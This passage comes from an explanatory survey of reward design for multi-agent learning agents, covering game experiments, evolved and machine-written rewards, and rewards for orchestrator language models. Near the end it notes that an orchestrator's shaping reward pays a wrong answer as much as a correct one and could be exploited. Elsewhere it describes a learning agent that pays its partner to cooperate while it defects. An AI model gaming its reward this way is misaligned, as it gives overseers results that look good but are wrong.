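own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets how strongly the agent cares about missing its target. A target of 0° makes it selfish, 45° makes it prefer an equal division, and 90° makes it an altruist that wants the rewards to go to others.

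The researchers used two games in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if some are left in the patch, so an agent that eats the last one destroys the patch for everyone. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too dirty, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. Each population had 30 agents, and the program drew five for each game. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target angle, while in mixed ones the angles varied around an average.

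Some of the results after training are below. The equality score is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
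| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it. The others worked for the group and neglected to collect apples for themselves, whichever agents they were playing with. McKee and colleagues call this a peculiar variant of the lazy agent problem. The agents work, but they have stopped learning the individual part of the task. If the program drew five of them for the same game, they might keep the river clean and leave the apples uncollected.

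The researchers measured how general the agents' skills were by comparing median rewards, which are high only if a typical agent does well. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. The agents played only with members of the population they had trained with, so the results indicate how well they cope with changing groups of familiar partners but don't establish whether they could cooperate with strangers.

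The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of altruism. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, but the researchers trained no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the mixed populations earned slightly more in total, but the difference in HarvestPatch was smaller than the variation between mixed populations. Among highly altruistic mixed populations, those with a wider spread of angles had somewhat higher medians in HarvestPatch, but there was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary methods to find the best mix for each game.

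Baker's agents also learned to cooperate in Cleanup and in Harvest, the game that HarvestPatch is based on. The uncertainty that was essential to reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma made no difference in these games, where random preferences that every agent could see were enough for cooperation.

### Where prosocial rewards help

In some games, a fixed prosocial reward leads agents to a better result even for themselves. One is the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. Suppose hunting together earns each player 2, foraging always earns 1, and a player that hunts alone loses 2. Both players do best by hunting together, and neither would gain by foraging while the other hunts. But each needs to be confident that the other will hunt.

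If a selfish player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, it does better to hunt when

2p − 2(1 − p) > 1

or when p is above 0.75. Two agents that start out unsure of each other will therefore both learn to forage. If a player values both payoffs equally, it also takes into account that its absence would hurt a partner who hunts alone, and the threshold falls to 0.375.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that if just one player is prosocial enough, learning leads both players to hunt. The prosocial player hunts even when it is unsure its partner will, and the partner learns that hunting brings a higher reward. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's own reward, can therefore gain by making it prosocial. In their experiments with simple two-player Stag Hunts,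 one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

The effect was weaker in more complicated games. In a version played on a grid, where the stag moves towards the nearest agent, one prosocial agent made little difference, though two did better. In a five-player game where the result depended on the lowest effort any player chose, the group coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also give two conditions under which prosocial rewards can backfire. The first is a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner can profit from exploiting a cooperator. The second, which applies even in a Stag Hunt, is a partner that cannot learn. If the partner forages regardless of what the prosocial agent does, the prosocial agent only hurts itself by continuing to hunt.

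### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot was designed to test agents with partners that had finished learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or a large majority on the road, so they have to drive well among human drivers and other companies' cars in both cases.

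Researchers can train their agents in a Melting Pot game for as long as they like, using any method. For the test, "bots" replace some of the players. DeepMind trained these bots separately, and the tested agents have never met them. The tested agents outnumber the bots in resident mode and are outnumbered in visitor mode. Neither group learns during the test. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, usually on a scale where 0 roughly matches random play and 1 roughly matches an agent trained specifically for that test.

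DeepMind created many of the bots with hand-set rewards for game events. In Cleanup, for example, it trained a bot in several simple behaviours by rewarding different events, then combined the behaviours with a short program so that the bot cleaned only if others were cleaning. Such rewards are useful for producing test partners that behave in a known way, though they would be a poor guide to winning.

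Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, once on each agent's own reward and once on the average reward of all players, which amounts to full sharing. The agents trained on shared reward did worse overall. In the Stag Hunt, when agents played with those they had trained with, two of the three algorithms did about as well with shared reward as with individual reward. When they played with the bots, the shared-reward agents scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them.

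In Cleanup, by contrast, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random play. A selfish agent has little reason to leave the orchard and clean the river, so groups of selfish agents never learn to keep the apples growing.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 games and 250 tests. Shared reward again did worse overall, but this time it gave the best results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in Cleanup and some of the harvesting games. The reversal in the Stag Hunt is a reason not to rely too much on the earlier result, which came from a single training run per algorithm and game. The later study used three runs each, but it also changed the algorithms and added new tests, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

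Exploitation only partly explains the lower overall scores. Both studies point out that sharing reward makes credit harder to assign and can produce lazy agents, so some agents trained on shared reward were less skilled. The scores alone don't show how much each problem contributed.

The main score also leaves out how the tested agents affect the other players. Leibo and colleagues found that the bots usually earned more when they played with agents trained on shared reward, except in games where those agents had failed to learn the task. A company that wants its agents to be pleasant for strangers to play with might accept a lower score for the agents, as the participants in the *Honor of Kings* study accepted a lower win rate.

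Both studies conclude that no fixed degree of sharing will do well in every game. An agent would have to be selfish in some situations and prosocial in others. Baker's random preferences are one way to train for this, but neither Baker nor the Melting Pot studies report results for his agents on Melting Pot's tests.

### Language models among strangers

The Concordia Contest applied Melting Pot's approach to agents that use language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams. The agents took part in five kinds of written scenario, such as haggling over prices, deciding whether to join a strike, or negotiating an alliance between two villages. They then faced new versions of these scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

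The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent, and they had particular trouble when they needed to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios.

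These results give little evidence of what the best language models can do now, because every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters. They also don't test reward sharing, because the teams wrote instructions and programs around the model and did not train it. But they show that agents can fail with strangers for reasons unrelated to a hand-set team reward, such as losing track of their goals.

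Testing an agent in several groups can also help explain why it cooperates. An agent that helps its partner may care about the partner's reward, or may simply gain from helping. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves that watching agents in a single group is generally not enough to work out their own rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic they are. Watching each agent in at least two sufficiently different groups can be enough. Three agents playing a two-player game can form three pairs, so an observer can watch each agent with two different partners.

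### Why Dota did not need reciprocity

None of this was a problem for OpenAI Five in Dota. Reciprocity is useful when an agent can gain from cooperating with someone who might betray it. In Dota, an agent can't gain from cooperating with the opposing team, because one team's win is the other's loss. Teammates do cooperate, but punishing a teammate would hurt the whole team. At τ = 1, a hero that refused to help a teammate who had taken its gold would lose exactly as much reward as the teammate.

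The question matters more when people join the team, because a human player may want a high personal score as well as a win, and may take gold that another hero could use better. OpenAI Five was not trained with teammates whose interests differed from its own. But a selfish player still loses when the team loses, so the conflict is much milder than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

OpenAI's reward would be harder to apply to a game without fixed teams, because its team spirit formula averages over a list of teammates. Baker's method could replace that formula without changing the event weights, since it only redistributes the rewards a game already gives.

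OpenAI had briefly tried something similar when it drew team spirit at random for each game. But each hero only ever shared rewards with the same teammates, and the network received the exact value of team spirit, so the heroes did not have to work out from a teammate's behaviour whose side it was on. Baker's largest experiments had five agents, half as many as a game of Dota. For larger groups, he suggests increasing reward sharing gradually, as OpenAI Five did.

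## Replacing hand-set rewards with evolved, learned or machine-written ones

A program can do part of the work that OpenAI's designers did by hand. It tries many rewards and keeps those whose agents do best on a measure that people still have to choose. The program may adjust only the reward weights, or how much agents value one another's rewards, and language models can now write complete reward functions.

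### Weights evolved from match results

DeepMind's agents played capture the flag in a version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents, which makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, built the reward from 13 game events that earn points or could earn them. Under the game's own scoring, a player gets 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 each for tagging any other opponent, picking up the flag and returning it. The other seven events, including being tagged and letting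 the opponents score, earn nothing.

The designers kept the list of events but replaced the points. They decided only whether each event was good or bad, and started each agent with weights of random size between 0.1 and 10. A method called population-based training then adjusted the weights of 30 agents as they learned:

1. The agents play two against two, mostly with others of similar skill, and each learns from its own weighted reward.
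2. From time to time, the program picks two agents and estimates from their ratings how often a team made up of one would beat a team made up of the other.
3. If one agent falls too far short, it copies the other's network, reward weights and training settings.
4. Each copied weight has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

The agents learn to maximise their weighted rewards, while the program selects weights by how often the agents using them win. Each change multiplies a weight, so a positive weight can never become negative, and doubling one takes four increases. If the designers had started with a positive weight on killing a hero, this search could not have found OpenAI's negative one.

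The list has separate entries for an agent's own captures and its teammate's, so the evolved weights also determine how much agents share rewards. The degree of sharing can differ between events, whereas OpenAI's team spirit applies the same proportion to all rewards.

The best weights changed during training. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base.

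### How much the evolved weights contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues' agents learned nothing when rewarded only for the result, which seems to contradict OpenAI's win-only experiment. The discount factor probably explains much of the difference. Jaderberg and colleagues used 0.99 at 15 decisions a second, so a reward lost half its weight for every 4.6 seconds of delay. The discounted reward for winning was therefore close to zero for nearly all of a five-minute game, whereas OpenAI's experiment used a one-hour horizon.

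A fairer test of the evolved weights is to compare them with the scoreboard's points in agents that trained in the same kind of population. Jaderberg and colleagues did this in a version of the game without opponents, which the agents had not practised. Two copies of each agent had to bring back as many flags as possible:

| Training | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Self-play, scoreboard points | 9 |
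| Population, scoreboard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved weights | 23 |
| Population, evolved weights and a memory that works at two speeds | 37 |

Evolving the weights raised the score from 14 to 23. But the scoreboard was a weak baseline, because its makers designed it for human players and included no penalties. Adding a penalty for letting opponents score might have closed some of the gap without any search.

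The agents also played with 40 people who had experience of such games, on maps that neither the agents nor the people had seen. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes the agents' cooperation with human teammates as successful. Teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A person and an agent together beat two agents about 5% of the time, while two people never did.

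Individual skill rather than cooperation may explain such results, as Carroll and colleagues warned. The agents hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in about half the time. The agents still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. It is also unclear how much the reward contributed, because every agent that played with people had evolved reward weights. These agents had also all practised with teammates from the population, which OpenAI Five never did.

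Two professional game testers looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single map, they could win consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. As in OpenAI's public Arena, skilled people could exploit agents that had stopped learning, but changing the map made this much harder.

### Ball chasing and passing

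Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used the same approach for simulated two-against-two football. The designers supplied four rewards: one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, one for running towards the ball, and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. The program evolved the weight of each reward, along with a separate discount factor for each, in a population of 32 agents. The separate discount factors meant an agent could give weight to a goal well in advance but to chasing the ball only in the next moment.

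At first the agents all ran to the ball. Over time, the reward for running towards it got a lower weight and a shorter horizon, while the horizon for scoring and conceding grew. OpenAI made a similar change by hand when it raised the "team spirit" setting and lengthened the horizon.

None of the four rewards is given for passing, yet passes of more than ten metres became steadily more common. Liu and colleagues also placed an agent with the ball behind two opponents, with a teammate free on the left or the right. In 100 attempts at each version, the agent completed 0 and 31 passes early in training, and 76 and 56 late in training.

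However, the experiment doesn't show that evolved weights are better than fixed ones, because Liu and colleagues didn't train any agents on the same four rewards with constant weights. The shaping rewards did help early in training, when agents that had them quickly began to beat an opponent that moved at random.

The football experiments also showed a problem with selecting rewards by win rate. Of three strong teams, A avoided defeat against B in 60% of games, B against C in 71%, and C against A in 65%, so which team looks best depends on which opponents are in the population. In a tournament among Liu and colleagues' new agents, one type had the highest rating, but another type did better against older teams. An evolved reward can therefore suit the population it evolved in without being the best reward for the game.

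### Evolved preferences for other agents' rewards

Win rate is a suitable measure when both members of a team win together. But in the apple-collecting games Cleanup and Harvest, selecting the highest-earning agents tends to select the selfish ones.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, confirmed this with a population of 50 agents. They added a second reward u to each agent's apples, calculated by a very small neural network:

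u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f lists how much each of the five players in a game has earned recently, starting with the agent itself, and w₁·f and w₂·f are weighted sums of that list. Earnings count half as much after about 27 steps. The designers chose these inputs, and the program evolved the other 14 numbers.

When each agent had its own reward network and the program selected agents by their own earnings, the extra reward made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent whose network rewarded it for helping others earned less, so selection tended to eliminate that network.

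The researchers then separated the reward network from the policy. In each game, all five agents shared one reward network but had different policies. The program scored each policy by what its own agent earned, and the reward network by what all five earned together. This method solved both games about as well as an earlier hand-designed reward that penalised inequality between agents. Agents with individual reward networks also did well when the program matched cooperative agents with each other, but that requires a reliable measure of which agents are cooperative.

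The designers no longer had to set the degree of sharing, but they still chose the group's total earnings as the goal. The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, the two halves of the formula had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to keep one another from picking too many apples. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to evolve such preferences separately for each game. They did not test a network from one game in the other, which would have measured reward transfer directly. Their method also gives every agent exact knowledge of what the others earn, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

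### Agents that learn to pay each other

Baker's randomised sharing and Wang's reward networks both change what an agent wants from the outside. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, instead let each agent decide what to pay the others. Besides its policy, an agent has a network that observes what the others do and gives each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

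1. The agents play a game.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its own reward from the game plus whatever the others paid it.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how its payments changed the others' learning, and adjusts them to increase its own reward from the game, minus a cost for paying.

In an example called Escape Room, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent holds a lever, which loses that second agent 1. Two ordinary learners never solve it, because neither gains anything by holding the lever. An extra reward of more than 1 makes holding it worthwhile, and the researchers allowed up to 2. Their agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and to the best total of 8 in a version where two agents have to hold the lever.

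Yang and colleagues also tried making it an ordinary action for an agent to reward another, but the results were much less reliable. Such a reward changes what the recipient learns, so its benefit appears only in later games, whereas ordinary training credits actions only for benefits within the same game.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other collected the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined reward was nearly as high as that of agents under a single central controller. Late in training, however, the harvester's network also mistakenly rewarded cleaning attempts that missed the waste, probably because its real partner no longer missed.

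Unlike team spirit, the rewards that agents give each other add to the total reward, because the giver keeps its own reward from the game and its policy is not penalised for giving. The penalty applies only when the agent adjusts the rewards it gives.

An agent can also use rewards to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent rewarded the learner for cooperating while it defected. Recipients could not refuse rewards. Because these rewards work by changing how a partner learns, they would have no effect on a teammate that had finished training. The method is therefore poorly suited to tests with unfamiliar fixed partners, which Yang and colleagues did not run.

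### Random rewards as a search for better strategies

Even when the original reward is right, training can get stuck in a poor strategy. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first training agents on randomly altered rewards.

Tang and colleagues begin with a Stag Hunt in which two players earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one goes for the stag, that player loses 20 and the other earns 3. They prove that with these rewards, ordinary training from random starting policies finds the stag strategy at most 9% of the time. If the loss is 100, the limit drops to 2%.

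They then drew all four payoffs at random, trained a pair of agents on each set and tested every pair in the original game. Many random sets make it less dangerous to hunt the stag alone, so agents learn to hunt together more easily. With N sets, the chance that at least one pair learns the stag strategy is at least

1 − 0.6ᴺ

or more than 99% for ten sets, however large the loss in the original game.

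For more complicated games, the designer supplies a list of events, as OpenAI did, and the program sets their weights at random. It picks the pair of agents that does best under the original reward and trains it further on that reward. The random weights only have to lead agents to a good strategy once, so they don't have to be a good long-term goal.

A designer who assumes that teamwork requires shared rewards can miss the best starting point for training. Tang and colleagues varied the reward for eating the other player and the degree of reward sharing in Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version without a penalty for losing mass, agents trained on the original reward scored 3.3. Agents with no reward for eating each other scored 5.1 with full sharing and 6.0 with no sharing. Further training on the original reward raised the 6.0 to 8.9. These agents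 had learned to hunt together and to feed parts of themselves to each other.

The different strategies also made useful practice partners, much as varied shaping weights did in the Overcooked ensembles. Tang and colleagues trained one agent with some of them and tested it with others. In the hardest test, the partner changed strategy halfway through the game. When the partner switched from cooperative to competitive, the agent earned 0.7 in the second half, close to the 0.8 of a purely competitive agent. When the partner switched the other way, the agent earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a purely cooperative one. The test partners were new to the agent, but they came from the same method and list of events as its training partners.

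### Rewards written by language models

A language model can choose the events as well as the weights, because it can read a game's source code and write a reward function as a program. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists several systems that do this, including Eureka, which repeatedly revises a reward using statistics from training. Most of them write a reward for one task and test it on the same task, so a good result shows only that the reward works on that task.

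GARDEN tests reward transfer directly. Urgun used two groups of related scenarios. One consists of kitchens in Overcooked, and the other of battles in SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft combat in which a team of units fights opponents that follow fixed rules. Each group has three scenarios for developing the reward and two that the language model never sees. The process has five steps:

1. Agents train on the three development scenarios with the game's built-in reward, which gives the language model a record of what goes wrong.
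2. The model reads the code and the training records, writes its own programs to analyse them, and may test draft rewards in up to two complete training runs before submitting one.
3. Agents train with the submitted reward on all three development scenarios. Two separate sessions each produce a reward, and the model can study the results before the next round. Three rounds produce six candidates.
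4. A fixed formula picks the winner, without any judgement by the model.
5. Urgun freezes the winning program and uses it to train new teams from scratch on the two unseen scenarios.

The formula averages the following over the three development scenarios:

(score with the new reward − score with the built-in reward) / max(score with the built-in reward, 1)

A kitchen score that rises from 100 to 130 therefore counts for 0.3, and so does a win rate that rises from 50% to 80%.

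The reward program receives the state of the game before and after each step, all the agents' actions and a limited memory. It returns a separate number for each agent, so the language model that writes the program also determines how to divide the reward between individuals and the team. People still supply the final goal, the choice of scenarios, the learning algorithm and the overall weight of the written reward. Performance is measured only by the final goal, delivering dishes in Overcooked and winning the battle in SMAX.

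In SMAX, a team of five trained with a model's first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 battles against six opponents. After analysing recordings of the fights, the model removed the penalties for individual units dying, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the rewards for attacking and dodging. The next team won 238 battles. Because several things changed at once, the individual penalties may not have been the main problem. In a kitchen game, the model detected that the cooks never used the second pot. It wrote a reward that accounted for which ingredients were needed, and scores rose by 33.5%.

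### What GARDEN's results measure

Urgun trained ten teams with each reward on every unseen scenario. The kitchen scores below are percentages of the score with the built-in reward:

| Reward | Forced Coordination kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 100% | 100% | 27.3% wins | 74.6% wins |
| GARDEN | 158.2% | 152.5% | 96.1% wins | 83.6% wins |

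In SMAX, the average win rate rose from 51.0% to 89.9%. Most of the gain came from the battle against 11 marines, where the built-in reward did worst. That reward is given for reducing the enemies' health and for winning. It has no separate term for keeping one's own units alive, so it was far from a reward that experts had refined.

Urgun also had the same language model write SMAX rewards with less information. The reward it wrote using only standard training reports led to an average win rate of 84.2%, and the one it wrote using a method modelled on Eureka led to 79.2%. The Eureka-style reward was the weakest of the three machine-written ones, but it still achieved nearly three-quarters of GARDEN's improvement over the built-in reward. GARDEN's search also used 155 model calls, compared with 18 for each alternative, and more than four times as much input text. Its lead could be due to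 better evidence, a more extensive search or both.

The six-point difference could also be due to chance, because Urgun ran only one search for each method. The ten teams show how much results vary between training runs with the same reward, but not how much the rewards would vary if the language model started again. A second search could reverse the difference.

Overcooked's usual settings reduce the built-in shaping during training, so that agents increasingly learn from the dishes they deliver. Urgun kept both the built-in and the written shaping constant. This treats them equally, but it means the gains of 58.2% and 52.5% are over an unusual version of the built-in reward, and the usual schedule might have produced a stronger baseline. Urgun had also looked at one of the unseen SMAX scenarios in pilot experiments, although it was not shown to the language model.

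Every team trained from scratch on the scenario where it was tested, and its members shared one network, so none of the tests involved policy transfer. A team trained with GARDEN's kitchen reward could still fail with a cook from another training run, as self-play agents usually did in the cross-play tests. Urgun also developed a separate reward for each game, so the evidence supports reward transfer between kitchens and between battles, but not from one game to another.

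### Rewards for teams of language models

Designers face the same decisions when the agents are language models. In many such teams, an orchestrator model divides a task among helpers and combines their results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the most openly documented commercial system that trains an orchestrator through reinforcement learning. It can direct up to 100 helpers.

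The rewards that Moonshot has described are based on how the orchestrator handles the whole run. This avoids dividing the reward among 100 helpers, but it gives no helper individual credit. A measure called Critical Steps penalises the orchestrator for padding the run with work that only looks parallel. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gives a more complete example of a hand-set reward. Its orchestrator receives one total for each run, made up of four parts:

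reward = correct answer + correct format + diversity + efficiency

The first part of the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format part is the share of rounds in which the output follows the required template. The diversity part is the average of two yes-or-no rewards, which encourage parallel work and trying different combinations of tools. The efficiency part depends partly on length.

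This reward has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the orchestrator keeps its shaping rewards even when the run fails. Leaving efficiency aside, a wrong answer with perfect format and full diversity marks earns 2, the same as a correct answer with perfect format and no diversity. Whether the orchestrator learns to exploit this depends on how often varied, parallel work also leads to correct answers.

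*SwarmBench* (2026) shows why parallel work is an imperfect thing to reward. It measures how many helpers run at once and how much time they save compared with working one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The extra helpers may have been waiting or repeating each other's work. The comparison doesn't establish that K2.5's training reward caused this, since the models differ in many other ways.

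### Cost, knowledge and generalisation

All these methods need some knowledge of the game, but they need it in different forms. They also differ in how much training the search requires and in what the researchers tested afterwards:

| Method | Cost of finding the reward | What people still supply | Evidence of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five's hand-set reward | Experts' time | Events, weights and sharing schedule | Agents beat new human opponents; the reward also worked in later versions of Dota |
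| Evolved weights, capture the flag | Training 30 agents together | Events, and whether each is good or bad | Agents coped with new maps, team sizes and teammates |
| Evolved weights, football | Training 32 agents together | Four rewards | Agents played teams from other training runs |
| Evolved social preferences | Training 50 agents and a population of reward networks | Inputs and the group's goal | Each reward network worked with many policies, in one game |
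| Learned payments | Extra games and updates for every agent | Maximum payment and its cost | No tests with strangers |
| Random weights | One training run per set of weights | Events and the range of weights | Agents adapted to new partners from the same method |
| GARDEN | Up to 33 short training runs and many calls to a language model | Final goal, source code and example scenarios | The reward worked in two new scenarios for each game |

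GARDEN provides the best evidence that rewards transfer, because its researcher kept the reward fixed and trained new agents elsewhere. Capture the flag provides broader evidence that policies transfer, but nobody used its evolved reward weights to train a new population. For a designer with several similar scenarios and a fast simulator, a machine-written reward now looks like a better first attempt than a simple default reward. Its advantage over a reward that experts have carefully built for one game is unproven.

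The compute needed to replace hand-set rewards depends mostly on how long it takes to train an agent. All of GARDEN's runs for one game add up to about 165 million steps, less than a tenth of what a single capture the flag agent needed. In Dota, training even a few full-strength teams to compare their rewards would have multiplied the compute used by an already enormous project.

Shorter runs would take less compute but could select the wrong reward. In OpenAI's experiment with fixed values of team spirit, for example, a search that stopped early would have selected no reward sharing. Population-based training partly avoids this problem by changing the reward weights as agents improve, but it still selects agents that win now over those whose reward would make them stronger later.
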